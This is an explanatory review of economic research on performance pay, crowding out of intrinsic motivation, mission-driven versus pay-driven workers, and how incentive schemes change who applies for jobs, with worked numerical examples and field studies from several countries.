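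Only 147 of their estimates concern employees' performance at work. Most of the others are about school grades, games, and good deeds such as giving blood. So the average is compatible with large effects in particular workplaces, such as the Chinese factories where a bonus raised hourly output by about 16 per cent. *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* (2023), a meta-analysis of studies in public administration, found that performance pay had a small positive effect. Reviewers disagree about whether pay usually helps a little or hardly at all, and neither average measures what happened to people's other motives.

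### What people say and what they do

Titmuss's prediction about blood has not held up well. Later researchers, including Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis, studied what real donors did when blood drives offered T-shirts, gift cards or time off work. IZA World of Labor reports that these rewards increased the supply of blood without attracting a larger share of unsuitable donors.

Some of the increase came from people who would have given blood anyway, at another drive or another time. When the American Red Cross offered rewards at some blood drives in northern Ohio and not at others, attendance fell at neighbouring drives without rewards. People also changed when they gave blood to collect a reward. If a drive gains twenty donors and eight of them would otherwise have gone to the next town, the total rises by only twelve. This shifting makes the rewards less effective, but it isn't crowding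 out, because the eight donors still give blood.

IZA World of Labor argues that studies finding harm have mostly relied on what people say they would do, or on people who knew researchers were watching them. Someone who tells an interviewer that money would make her less willing to give blood, or to accept a nuclear waste site, may be trying to sound like a good citizen. People who don't know they are in a study have less reason to do that. This is a serious objection to the Swiss surveys, which asked residents about a hypothetical decision. It is weaker against the daycare study, which recorded when parents actually arrived, and against the festival experiment, whose workers didn't know they were in a study.

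Most of the rewards in the blood studies were gifts rather than cash, and donors were often already used to them. Donors may have seen a T-shirt as a thank-you, but they might have seen $50 as a wage. The results show that small gifts usually don't discourage donation, but not what would happen if a country with a long tradition of unpaid donation started paying cash.

### When is crowding out likely?

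The risk seems greatest when a principal introduces a small cash payment for something people had been doing out of duty or interest. A small payment does little to offset any loss of motivation, and people are unlikely to see cash as a token of thanks. People who have never done the task, or never been paid for it, are also more likely to draw conclusions from the offer.

People expect to be paid in most jobs, so a salary gives them no reason to think that the work is unpleasant or that they are no longer doing a good deed. A new bonus might give them one. For example, nurses who have never been offended by their wages could be offended if their hospital started paying them for each patient they comfort.

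It isn't clear whether pay weakens motivation most in the most committed people. They have more motivation to lose, and Huffman and Bognanno found the largest declines among conscientious workers, although they treat this result as exploratory. But Dessi and Rustichini found that money did not affect strong motivation. The two studies may have involved different motives. Huffman and Bognanno's festival workers had little reason to sign people up beyond a sense that they should do their job properly, whereas Dessi and Rustichini's participants wanted to find out how good they were, and being paid doesn't make a test of ability less informative.

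### Does it outlast the incentive?

If crowding out usually lasted, people would do less after a temporary payment ended than they did before it began. According to IZA World of Labor, blood donors gave no less after rewards ended than before they began. In rural India, teachers at informal schools came to work more often when researchers monitored and rewarded their attendance, and they still came more often than teachers at other schools after the scheme ended.

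Conservation programmes offer a good test because many pay landowners for only a few years. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 farmers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conservation. On average, payments increased conservation, with no sign of crowding out after they stopped. But as Monash University's *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?* notes, many of the experiments were short and took place in controlled settings. Farmers' behaviour a few minutes after a payment ends may not predict their behaviour a few years later.

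Two studies of real programmes also found no crowding out. In one, Esther Blanco, Ivo Steimanis and colleagues studied people whom a Colombian programme had stopped paying while it kept paying others. The researchers found no loss of motivation and no drop in donations, even though these people had an obvious reason to feel resentful.

The longest follow-up comes from Uganda, where a programme offered landowners in randomly chosen villages two years of payments to protect their forests and plant native trees. Six years after the last payment, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues let 753 landowners choose a package of tree seedlings (*Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, 2023). Eucalyptus harms the soil and groundwater, but it grows faster than native trees and brings in money sooner, so choosing native trees meant giving up income. In the villages that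 had received the offer, an average of 61 per cent of the seedlings landowners chose were native, compared with 58 per cent in the other villages. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the two groups gave similar answers to questions about their motives.

Less reassuringly, 31 per cent of landowners in the villages that had received the offer said they had planted trees in the past year, compared with 40 per cent elsewhere. For native trees, which the programme had paid for, the figures were about 12 and 13 per cent. The study also had no record of landowners' motivation before the programme began, and many eligible landowners never joined, which would make any effect on those who took the money harder to detect.

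Most of this evidence suggests that crowding out rarely lasts long after the payment stops, but the daycare parents and the festival workers are exceptions. The festival researchers followed the workers only until the end of the afternoon, so they might have recovered by the next day. The Ugandan landowners knew their land well and could see what native trees did for it, so they had little reason to judge the trees' value by whether someone was paying for them.

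## Is a pay-driven agent more predictable than a mission-driven one?

A manager who introduces a bonus can't tell whether it will weaken the motives her staff already have. A purely pay-driven worker has no other motives to weaken, so in principle she could predict what he will do from his contract, the measure his pay depends on and the opportunities open to him.

Suppose a courier can deliver 40 parcels on a Sunday and wants at least $90 to give up his day off. He will turn down $2 a parcel, which would earn him $80, but accept $2.50, which would earn him $100. A mission-driven colleague who believes the parcels contain urgent medicines might come in for $2 a parcel, or for nothing. To predict whether she will come in, the manager has to know how much she cares about the patients and whether she thinks Sunday deliveries help them.

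Even with the first courier, the manager had to know what a day off was worth to him. So we can claim at most that she has less to find out about a pay-driven worker than about a mission-driven one.

### Eighteen ways to make people press two keys

In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested this claim quite directly. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately, and scored a point for each pair of presses. Everyone received $1. The researchers randomly assigned people to 18 versions of the task, which differed in what further motivation, if any, they offered.

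They then used a simple model in which people keep pressing until one more point is as tiring as it is rewarding. The reward includes the pay and whatever else motivates people. The researchers fitted the model to the average scores at three rates of pay and checked it against the average scores at two other rates.

| Pay for the score | Model's prediction | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Used to fit the model | 1,521 |
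| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,893 | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | Used to fit the model | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,116 | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | Used to fit the model | 2,175 |

Both predictions were within 1 per cent of the result. In the fitted model, once there is any pay, the score is roughly proportional to the 33rd root of the piece rate. Quadrupling the rate therefore raises the score by about 4 per cent, and multiplying the rate by ten raises the score by only about 7 per cent.

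The lowest rate was the harder test, because a tiny payment might have offended people and crowded out their other motives. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the three results used to fit the model and asked them to forecast the other 15. Their average forecast for the lowest rate was more than 200 points too low, and about 35 per cent of them expected people to do worse than with no pay. The experts had overestimated how much other motives would interfere with the effect of pay. But the researchers acknowledge that pressing keys is dull, so people may have had little enjoyment to lose.

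The effects of other motives were fairly predictable too. In six versions of the experiment, people had no piece rate of their own but had some other reason to try, such as a donation to the Red Cross or a promise to show them how they compared with others. The experts' average forecasts put these six in the right order and were never wrong by more than 7 per cent. Predictions based on earlier published experiments missed by more than twice as much on average.

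The experts did misjudge how people would respond to the size of the donation. They expected people to score about 80 points more when the Red Cross received 10 cents per 100 points instead of 1 cent, but the averages were almost the same, at 1,918 and 1,907. People who cared about the amount should have worked harder for the larger donation, so these people seem to have liked the idea of helping without paying much attention to how much they helped. A manager who knew only that they wanted to help the Red Cross would have made the same mistake.

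The workers in this experiment weren't purely pay-driven, since someone who cared only about pay would have had no reason to press a key when the score earned nothing. Some may have feared that the researchers would withhold the $1 if they didn't try. The model also predicts an average across about 550 people and treats them all as identical. With no piece rate, 20 per cent of people scored below 1,000, so a forecast of 1,521 for each person would often have been badly wrong. With a piece rate, fewer than 8 per cent scored that low.

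Knowing the average value of a payment wasn't enough to predict effort either. In one version, people had a 1 per cent chance of earning $1 for every 100 points, which is worth 1 cent on average. They scored 1,896, compared with 2,029 when the cent was guaranteed. The model predicts a score of about 1,896 for a guaranteed payment of only a tenth of a cent. To predict the lower score, a manager would need to know how people feel about long odds as well as how much they want money.

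### When higher pay has unexpected effects

Economists usually expect people to work harder when their pay temporarily rises, because they can earn more now and rest later, as Goette, Huffman and Fehr explain. In *Do Workers Work More if Wages Are High?*, Fehr and Goette (2007) tested this with bicycle messengers, who could choose both how long and how hard to work. When their pay rose, the messengers worked many more hours and produced more in total, but less per hour. If hours rise by 30 per cent and total output by 20 per cent, for example, output per hour falls by about 8 per cent.

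The messengers may have been more tired from working longer. Or they may have had a daily earnings target and eased off once they reached it. Colin Camerer and his coauthors had proposed a similar explanation in 1997 for why New York taxi drivers went home early on days when their hourly earnings were high. A driver who wants $200 a day works eight hours at $25 an hour but only five at $40. Although he cares only about money and his own time, a forecaster who didn't know about the target would get his hours wrong.

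Very high pay can also make people try harder without doing better. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues asked 87 people in rural India to play six games that required memory, creativity or a steady hand. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest prize was close to what the average person in rural India spent in a month. People offered that prize reached the top level in 6 per cent of their games, compared with 22 per cent for the middle prize and 26 per cent for the smallest.

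In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues gave 24 MIT students two tasks, each worth up to $30 in one round and up to $300 in another. When more money was at stake, the students pressed keys faster but did worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to 10. DellaVigna and Pope later used almost the same key-pressing task. Their model may have worked so well partly because the task required effort but hardly any thought.

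High pay doesn't reliably harm performance. *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses to high-powered incentives* (Macera, 2025) repeated the adding task with students in Chile and also multiplied the pay by ten. Among 144 students who were new to the task, performance fell by 6 per cent, which could have been chance. It rose by 9 per cent among students who could first practise for up to 20 minutes, and by 12 per cent among those who had volunteered knowing what the task was. Even in the first group, about 40 per cent of students did better with the higher pay.

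Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested 1,236 college students in Nairobi on problems that people often get wrong because an easy answer comes to mind. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The highest rewards in the study were 100 times the usual laboratory payment and more than a month's income. Students took 40 per cent longer to answer for these rewards, but their answers improved very little or not at all.

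So pay may be a better guide to how hard people try than to whether they succeed. The same could be true of any strong motive. In a third experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students in Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three anagrams in private, but only 0.67 when standing in front of the group, even though the pay for each anagram was the same. A mission-driven worker who badly wants to succeed might also do worse under pressure.

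### Predicting the aim and predicting the means

A forecast can be right about an agent's goal but wrong about how he will pursue it. In the key-pressing experiment, 48 people scored more than 4,000 points, although a pilot study had suggested that nobody could physically score more than 3,500. They had probably used a program to press the keys, which the instructions forbade. The model is right that people want points when points earn money, but it describes how tired their fingers get, which doesn't apply to someone running a program.

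DellaVigna and Pope had announced in advance that they would exclude such scores, because the pilot study had alerted them to the possibility. Without the pilot, they might have discovered the problem only when they saw the results. Employers often discover problems with a new bonus that way. They can be fairly sure that pay-driven staff will try to raise the measure, but the staff know more about how to raise it. The software vendor could have predicted that its salespeople would want more commission, but it still lost money on the discounts when they timed their deals to earn a higher commission.

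A mission-driven agent can be easier to predict in this respect. A call-centre worker who wants to solve callers' problems won't hang up on them to shorten his average call, and his manager can predict this without knowing anything about the phone system. To predict the same of a pay-driven worker, she would need to know that he would get caught or that hanging up wouldn't raise his pay.

The mission-driven worker may also surprise his manager. He might give a caller a refund he has no authority to give, or spend an afternoon on one difficult case while the queue grows. His manager can expect him to try to help callers, but his idea of helping them may differ from hers.

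A pay-driven agent is more predictable than a mission-driven one when the manager changes the pay and there are only a few well-understood ways to earn it. When there are many ways, including some she hasn't thought of, she can't predict much about what he will do from knowing that he wants the money.

### A model of the mission-driven agent

In Besley and Ghatak's model, an agent whose effort e costs him e²/2 succeeds with probability e = b + m, where b is his bonus for success and m is the value he places on success for its own sake. A manager who knows b still has to find out m to predict how likely he is to succeed. She also needs m to choose the best bonus, along with V, the value of success to the principal.

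The principal keeps V − b if the project succeeds, so on average she gets

(V − b)·(b + m)

Raising the bonus slightly makes success more likely, which gains her V − b for each extra unit of probability. But she must also pay the larger bonus whenever the project succeeds, which happens with probability b + m. The best bonus makes the gain equal to the cost, so that V − b = b + m. This gives

b = (V − m)/2 and e = (V + m)/2

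Suppose V is 1. A pay-driven agent, with m = 0, gets a bonus of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. If m is 0.4, the best bonus falls to 0.3 and the probability of success rises to 0.7. The principal's average gain rises from 0.25 to 0.49. Besley and Ghatak assume that V and m add up to less than 1, so that even the ideal effort is a valid probability. These numbers violate this assumption, but the formulas still hold because 0.7 is a valid probability.

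The formulas apply only while the agent has no better offer elsewhere. The mission-driven agent's gain from the job is e²/2, which is 0.245 when e is 0.7. If another employer with no mission offers him a job worth 0.32 to him, the principal has to raise his gain to 0.32 to keep him. This requires an e of 0.8, which she can get with a bonus of 0.4. To keep a pay-driven agent with the same offer, she would need a bonus of 0.8. Both agents would then work equally hard, but she would keep 0.48 on average with the mission-driven agent and 0.16 with the pay-driven one.

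A forecaster using this model could also easily misread a comparison between organizations. Suppose the staff of one charity share its mission (m = 0.4), while the staff of another care less about its mission (m = 0.1). With V still at 1 and no better offers, the first charity pays a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The second pays 0.45 and succeeds 55 per cent of the time. Someone who compared the two might conclude that bonuses reduce effort, although a larger bonus would make the staff of either charity work harder.

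According to research that Besley and Ghatak cite, for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit hospitals do. This is what we would expect if managers of non-profits care more about the hospital's mission. But non-profits' results may also be harder to measure, which would be a reason to avoid bonuses even if their managers cared only about money.

### Do people work harder for a mission they share?

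Comparing people in different jobs makes this question hard to answer, because those who choose to work for a charity may differ in many ways from those who don't. Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong avoided this problem in *Motivating Agents* (2016) by assigning people to organizations at random. Their participants prepared letters for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign in the 2012 American presidential election. The researchers had asked about political preferences weeks earlier, so they knew whether each participant supported the assigned candidate or his opponent.

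People whose mission matched their preferences produced considerably more than those whose mission didn't. Performance pay also raised output, but mainly among mismatched workers. The first result fits the model well, but the second is harder to explain, because adding 0.2 to b should add 0.2 to e whatever the agent's m. The matched workers may already have been working about as fast as they could, or the pay may have reduced their enthusiasm for the campaign. These two explanations would lead to different forecasts for a job where people had more room to improve.

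Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Kelsey Jack studied hairdressers in Zambia who had agreed to promote HIV prevention and sell condoms for a public health organization (*No Margin, No Mission?*, 2014). Some hairdressers volunteered, some kept part of the price of each pack, and some earned stars on a chart displayed in their salons. Those who earned stars sold more than both other groups, so a forecast based only on pay would have been wrong.

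The stars worked partly because the hairdressers cared about the cause and partly because the charts let them compare themselves with others. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra effort came from the mission, since a hairdresser who wanted more stars than her neighbour could have been just as keen to win them for selling shampoo.

In Pakistan, Muhammad Yasir Khan compared two ways of motivating community health workers, who visit families at home. Some heard more about the public health mission of their work, while others could earn a bonus for part of it. Emphasizing the mission improved their work more broadly, whereas the bonus mainly improved the task that earned it. The multitask model predicts this pattern. A manager can forecast the effect of a bonus by looking at what it pays for, but the effect of emphasizing the mission depends on what the workers think the mission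 requires.

### Biased agents and changed missions

People who care about their work often care about it in a one-sided way. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), Canice Prendergast argues that a principal may want biased officials, because officials who care strongly about the outcome put more effort into their cases. The useful bias depends on the job. A social worker might do better if he is more sympathetic to his clients than the government is, and a police officer if she is more hostile to suspects.

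Suppose ten people apply for a benefit, and six of them deserve it but need help to prove it. An indifferent official on a salary makes no enquiries and rejects them all, so he makes six mistakes. A sympathetic official helps all ten. He finds the evidence for the six deserving applicants, but he also talks himself into approving two of the others. The government does better with the sympathetic official, who makes only two mistakes.

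His supervisor can also use his bias to predict which mistakes he is likely to make. She should check the applications he approves and can worry less about those he rejects. But she has to know which way he leans, because with an official who was hostile to applicants, she would need to focus on the rejections instead.

An agent's commitment can become a problem when the principal changes the mission, whereas a pay-driven agent would carry on as before. In Besley and Ghatak's model, suppose again that V is 1 and m is 0.4, so the bonus is 0.3 and the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A new director then changes the organization's aims, which lowers m to 0.1. If she leaves the bonus at 0.3, the success rate drops to 40 per cent. If she raises it to its new best level of 0.45, the success rate recovers only to 55 per cent.

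This can make an organization reject otherwise worthwhile changes. Suppose a reform would raise V from 1 to 1.1 but lower m from 0.4 to 0.2 because the staff dislike it. The principal's average gain would fall from 0.49 to about 0.42, even with the best new bonus. With purely pay-driven staff, the same reform would raise her gain from 0.25 to about 0.30. Besley and Ghatak give this as a reason people often complain that public bureaucracies are conservative.

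They suggest that Margaret Thatcher's efforts to change the mission of Britain's public bureaucracies reduced motivation there in a similar way, but they don't test this interpretation against other explanations. They also expect motivation to recover as the organization recruits people who prefer the new mission, so a forecast for the first year after such a change may be wrong for the tenth.

The principal can sometimes do better by compromising. Suppose a school's curriculum can lie anywhere from 0 (entirely secular) to 1 (strongly religious). The head prefers 0 and the teacher prefers 1. A success is worth 1 to the head and 0.6 to the teacher under their own preferred curriculum, and each value falls by half the square of the curriculum's distance from that preference. If the head insists on 0, her V is 1 and the teacher's m is 0.1, so the best bonus is 0.45 and the probability of success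 is 0.55. If they agree on 0.5, V falls to 0.875 but m rises to 0.475. The best bonus then falls to 0.2, and the probability of success rises to 0.675.

The head's average gain rises from about 0.30 to 0.46, although she no longer has the curriculum she wanted. But the promise of a compromise will motivate the teacher only if he believes she won't go back to a secular curriculum once he has taken the job.

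### How the three agents compare

The table compares how a pay-driven, a mission-driven and a metric-internalizing worker would respond to four changes. The evidence comes from people with mixed motives, so it can only suggest what a worker with a single motive would do. Entries marked "theory" follow from the definition of the agent or from one of the models.

| | Pay-driven | Mission-driven | Metric-internalizing |
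|---|---|---|---|
| The employer pays for a different measure | Works towards the new measure (theory, with some evidence that people follow pay) | Keeps serving the mission, but may shift effort towards the part that pays (theory) | Keeps following the old measure, at least for a while (evidence from short experiments) |
| The bonus stops | Stops working for it (theory) | Carries on, occasionally with less enthusiasm than before the bonus began (mixed evidence) | Keeps following the measure (evidence from short experiments) |
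| Nobody checks the work | Neglects whatever doesn't affect his pay (theory, with some evidence from factories) | Still takes care, but follows his own view of the mission (theory) | Keeps trying to raise the measure if she can see it (theory) |
| A rival offers more money | Leaves if the job is otherwise no worse (theory) | Stays unless the extra money is worth more to him than the mission (theory) | May leave, and may take her attachment to the measure with her (a guess) |

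The factory evidence is that hidden defects rose when Chinese workers received a bonus for quantity. The short experiments are the ones on surrogation.

The last entry is the least certain. If a help desk technician who believes in closing as many tickets as possible joins a company that doesn't count them, she might keep her own tally. She might just as easily forget about ticket counts within a month because nobody around her mentions them.

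## Which kinds of people do incentive schemes attract?

A pay-driven worker is more likely than a mission-driven one to leave when a rival employer offers more money. A change in pay therefore affects who does a job as well as how hard they work at it. Economists call the first effect selection and the second the incentive effect.

A before-and-after comparison of output mixes a pay scheme's effect on effort with its effect on who works there. Suppose a workshop has ten workers on a flat wage, five who make two chairs a day and five who make four. It then starts paying by the chair. Nobody works harder, but two of the slow workers leave and two fast ones join because they can now earn more there. Average output rises from 3 chairs a day to 3.4. A manager who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the new scheme had made her staff work 13 per cent harder.

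She would be disappointed if she tried it at a second workshop where nobody could leave or join. If the two fast workers came from a competitor, the competitor lost the output that she gained.

Selection can also look like crowding out. If a hospital introduces bonuses and its staff seem less devoted a year later, the bonuses may have weakened their motives, or the most devoted employees may have left.

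### The windscreen installers

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, analysed Safelite's records on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company phased the change in gradually, he could observe most of them under both schemes. The new scheme paid about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour.

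Lazear expected a switch from hourly pay to a piece rate with guaranteed minimum pay to attract better workers. A firm that pays by the hour sets a minimum standard, and in his model everyone does just enough to meet it. The fastest workers gain nothing from their speed, so they may go to a firm that rewards it. A piece rate gives them a reason to stay, while the guarantee leaves the slowest workers no worse off than they were under hourly pay. Average ability should therefore rise, and so should the gap in ability between the best and worst workers.

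Lazear found that output per installer was 36 per cent higher under piece rates, after adjusting for the season and the year. When he compared each installer only with himself, the gain was 20 per cent. So a little over half of the increase came from the same people producing more, and Lazear attributes much of the rest to changes in who worked there.

These percentages are differences in logarithms, which understate large gains. Converted to ordinary percentages, the gains are about 43 and 22 per cent. The published version, *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 2000), gives the total as 44 per cent.

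The part that Lazear attributes to selection is what remains after he accounts for individual workers, so it could include other effects. He notes, for example, that the scheme would have looked better than it was if Safelite had moved its best installers to piece rates first.

Lazear also looked at who left. The monthly departure rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a fifth, but fast installers became less likely to leave relative to slow ones. The evidence on new recruits is weaker. They fitted 3.00 windows a day, compared with 3.17 for colleagues hired before the change. Lazear argues that they would have fitted more with equal experience, but he acknowledges that his estimate of how much experience helps partly reflects slow installers leaving.

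Sick leave is the clearest example of selection. Average paid sick time fell by almost 60 per cent under piece rates, yet individual installers took about as much as before. The people who took the most sick time had left, and their replacements took less.

### Who chooses variable pay?

Company records rarely show what workers are like apart from their output. Dohmen and Falk (2011), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, therefore studied selection in a laboratory, where 360 students at the University of Bonn multiplied one-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. For the first five minutes, everyone earned 10 points per correct answer. For another ten minutes of work, the students then chose between a fixed 400 points and a variable scheme, which for one group was the same piece rate as before.

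In that group, the students who chose the piece rate solved an average of 61 problems in ten minutes, and those who chose fixed pay solved 30. In the first five minutes, when they were all on the same piece rate, they had solved 27.3 and 13.8 respectively. Doubling those scores to match the longer session gives a gap of 27 problems, compared with the final gap of 31, so most of the difference existed before anyone chose a contract. The students on fixed pay barely slowed down, but they had little else to do in a laboratory.

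Two other groups had different alternatives to fixed pay. Students in one group could compete against another student for 1,300 points, with nothing for the loser. Students in the other could split their combined piece-rate earnings equally with a partner. More productive students also preferred variable pay in these groups.

Willingness to take risks also affected students' choices. Each extra point on an 11-point scale made a student about 5 percentage points more likely to choose the piece rate and about 9 percentage points more likely to enter the contest. Across all three groups, 70 per cent of men and 46 per cent of women chose variable pay. The gap was mostly due to differences in attitudes to risk and in performance on the task. An employer who introduces bonuses to attract faster workers may also attract people who are more willing to take risks, which matters if they are managing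 other people's money.

How much students trusted others or returned favours made almost no difference to their choice. But multiplying numbers helps nobody, so the task gave mission-driven students no cause to care about. To find out whether pay attracts or deters such people, we need to study jobs they might want for reasons other than pay.

### How a higher wage can change the mix

Suppose a clinic is recruiting from 60 people. Elsewhere, 20 of them could earn $400 a month, 20 could earn $500 and 20 could earn $600, with more able people earning more. Half of the people at each wage are mission-driven and value working at the clinic as much as an extra $100 a month. Each person applies if the job is worth at least as much to them as their alternative.

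| | Clinic pays $400 | Clinic pays $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30 | 50 |
| Average outside wage of applicants | $433 | $480 |
| Mission-driven applicants | 20 | 30 |
| Mission-driven share | 67% | 60% |

At $400, the clinic attracts everyone from the lowest level and the mission-driven people from the middle one. At $500, it attracts everyone from the two lower levels and the mission-driven people from the top. Average ability rises, but the mission-driven share falls. If the clinic fills ten posts by choosing applicants at random, it can expect about seven mission-driven hires at $400 and six at $500.

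The higher wage attracts ten more mission-driven applicants without putting any off, but it also attracts ten people who only want the money. If the clinic tests its applicants and hires the ten most able, all ten are mission-driven at either wage, because only mission-driven people would give up a better-paid job to work there. By paying the higher wage, the clinic then hires staff who are more able and just as committed.

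The result also depends on ability and public spirit being unrelated in the population. Suppose instead that people who could earn $400 elsewhere place no value on the clinic's mission, those who could earn $500 value it at $50, and those who could earn $600 value it at $100. A wage of $400 attracts only the least able, who don't care about the mission. Raising it to $500 attracts everyone, so average ability and average public spirit both rise.

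Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) proved more general versions of both results in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. In their model, a higher wage always raises the average quality of applicants. It lowers their average public spirit if quality and public spirit are unrelated, and raises it if public-spirited people are sufficiently more valuable to other employers. A government can't determine from theory alone which case it is in.

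### Recruiting for Mexico's poorest municipalities

Dal Bó and his coauthors tested the model when the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents in 2011. The agents would find out what people needed in some of the country's poorest and most violent municipalities and report it to the federal government. The researchers randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos. The 2,254 applicants then took a three-hour exam that covered reasoning, personality and motivation.

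The higher wage attracted more able people. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs, and on average they scored half a question higher on a 12-question reasoning test. The higher wage also made posts easier to fill. About 43 per cent of the people selected at the lower wage took the job, and the higher wage raised this by 15 percentage points, mainly because recruiters reached more of the people they had selected.

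The results on public spirit are mixed. Applicants at the higher wage scored slightly better on a standard questionnaire about public service, particularly on social justice and compassion. They were also a little more generous in a hypothetical game about sharing money. But about 51 per cent said they had done charity work in the past year, compared with 61 per cent at the lower wage. After Dal Bó and colleagues adjusted for having tested several outcomes, the evidence for this difference was at least as strong as the evidence for the difference in overall questionnaire scores.

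The researchers conclude that higher pay did not harm motivation. It seems safer to say that higher pay clearly attracted more able applicants and had no large effect on their public spirit in either direction. Applicants may also have exaggerated their virtues, since they did not know whether their answers would affect their chances, but the researchers argue that the pattern of answers shows little sign of this.

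### Health workers in Uganda and Zambia

Advertising higher pay had a worse effect in Uganda. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) studied how BRAC, a large non-governmental organization, recruited part-time health promoters. The promoters visit households, give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and earn money by selling products such as soap and painkillers. Their earnings vary widely, so leaflets could advertise different earnings for the same job. In some villages the leaflets said a promoter would earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), in others up to 30,000, and in others at least 7,000 (about $2).

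According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, advertising the highest earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But women who had already volunteered in health care were less likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while women who had never done so were more likely to. After two years, recruits who had seen the high figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who had seen the low one. They also did fewer of the checks before and after birth.

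Deserranno could also test why this happened, because she had shown the leaflets to a separate group of 6,845 women without inviting them to apply. In the villages with the highest pay figure, women were 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put earning money ahead of helping the community, a view held by about 40 per cent of the comparison group. The wage therefore changed what some women thought the job was, which doesn't happen in the clinic example.

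The higher dropout rate is harder to interpret. A woman who expected $59 a month and earned $5 might quit even if she cared deeply about her neighbours' health. Disappointment could also have made her work less hard, so some of the difference in performance may come from the unmet expectation rather than the kind of person who applied. In response to the results, BRAC told candidates more clearly that the role is voluntary and said less about the money.

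In Zambia, a different kind of advertisement had the opposite effect on performance. In 2010 the country created the post of community health assistant as part of an effort to build a professional public workforce. Some districts advertised the job by stressing its benefits to the community, which made it look like the informal health work people already knew, while others stressed career prospects. The job was the same, so any difference in performance should come mainly from who applied and who got hired.

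Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) found in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* that the career advertisement attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, as critics of such incentives would expect, but this difference came only from the less talented applicants. The more talented applicants it attracted were just as public-spirited as the others, and they were the ones hired.

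They also did the job better. An earlier version of the study, *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, reports that they made 29 per cent more household visits. Ashraf and colleagues found that in the areas where these assistants worked, more people used local health facilities and child malnutrition was 25 per cent lower. These effects are large for a change in an advertisement, but two assistants more than doubled the health staff of the average community, so their quality would have mattered a good deal.

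Recruitment does not always make a difference. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested recruitment, community monitoring and financial incentives in Sierra Leone, and found that monitoring and incentives improved services but recruitment had little effect.

### Separating recruitment from effort

A government that advertises a bonus normally has to pay it, so if its new teachers do well, it can't tell whether the bonus attracted better teachers or made ordinary ones try harder. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) solved this problem in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* by assigning contracts twice.

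The researchers first divided the labour markets for new primary school teachers in Rwanda at random. In some, jobs were advertised with a bonus for the best-performing teachers, and in others with fixed pay. Once the recruits had started work, the researchers unexpectedly assigned each school at random to one of the two contracts. Some teachers who had applied for a bonus therefore worked for fixed pay, and some who had applied for fixed pay could earn a bonus. An extra payment was meant to ensure that nobody lost out from the switch.

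This produces four groups of teachers. The scores below are invented to show how the comparisons work.

| | Works for fixed pay | Works for a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for fixed pay | 50 | 54 |
| Applied for a bonus | 49 | 53 |

The teachers in each row applied for the same contract and differ only in how the school pays them, so the difference across a row, 4 points, is the incentive effect. The teachers in each column have the same contract but applied for different ones, so the difference down a column, −1 point, is the selection effect. A researcher who had only the usual two groups, the top left and the bottom right, would see a gain of 3 points and could not tell that the bonus had attracted slightly worse teachers.

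By the second year of the real experiment, the bonus raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort alone, and by 0.20 with selection included. The teachers who had applied for the bonus gave away less money in a game meant to measure their concern for pupils, so they seem to have been less mission-driven, but their pupils learned at least as much.

A scheme may therefore be worth adopting even if it attracts recruits who are less public-spirited on average. Public spirit matters more in jobs where the employer can't measure most of what she wants, because she then relies on people to do work the scheme doesn't reward. The Rwandan bonus rewarded several aspects of teaching, including attendance, lesson preparation and pupils' results, so a less devoted teacher would have had fewer unrewarded tasks to neglect.

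### Honest and dishonest applicants

Public jobs can also attract people who hope to profit from them. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) asked students in India to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. Honest totals average 147, so a student who reports 200 has almost certainly cheated. Students who reported higher totals were more likely to want a government job. The game seems relevant to conduct at work, because government nurses who appeared to cheat at it were also more likely to be absent without good reason.

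*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) reports the reverse in Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world. Students who cheated in a dice game were less likely to want public-sector jobs. They cared more about money and preferred the private sector, where pay was higher.

Both results make sense if dishonest people go where they can make the most money. Suppose a private job pays $600 a month and a government job pays $500. If officials can collect another $200 in bribes, the government job is worth $700 to someone willing to take them. An honest person will choose it only if she values public service at $100 or more. If there are no bribes to collect, the government job attracts only people who value public service that much, and in Denmark those people tended to be more honest.

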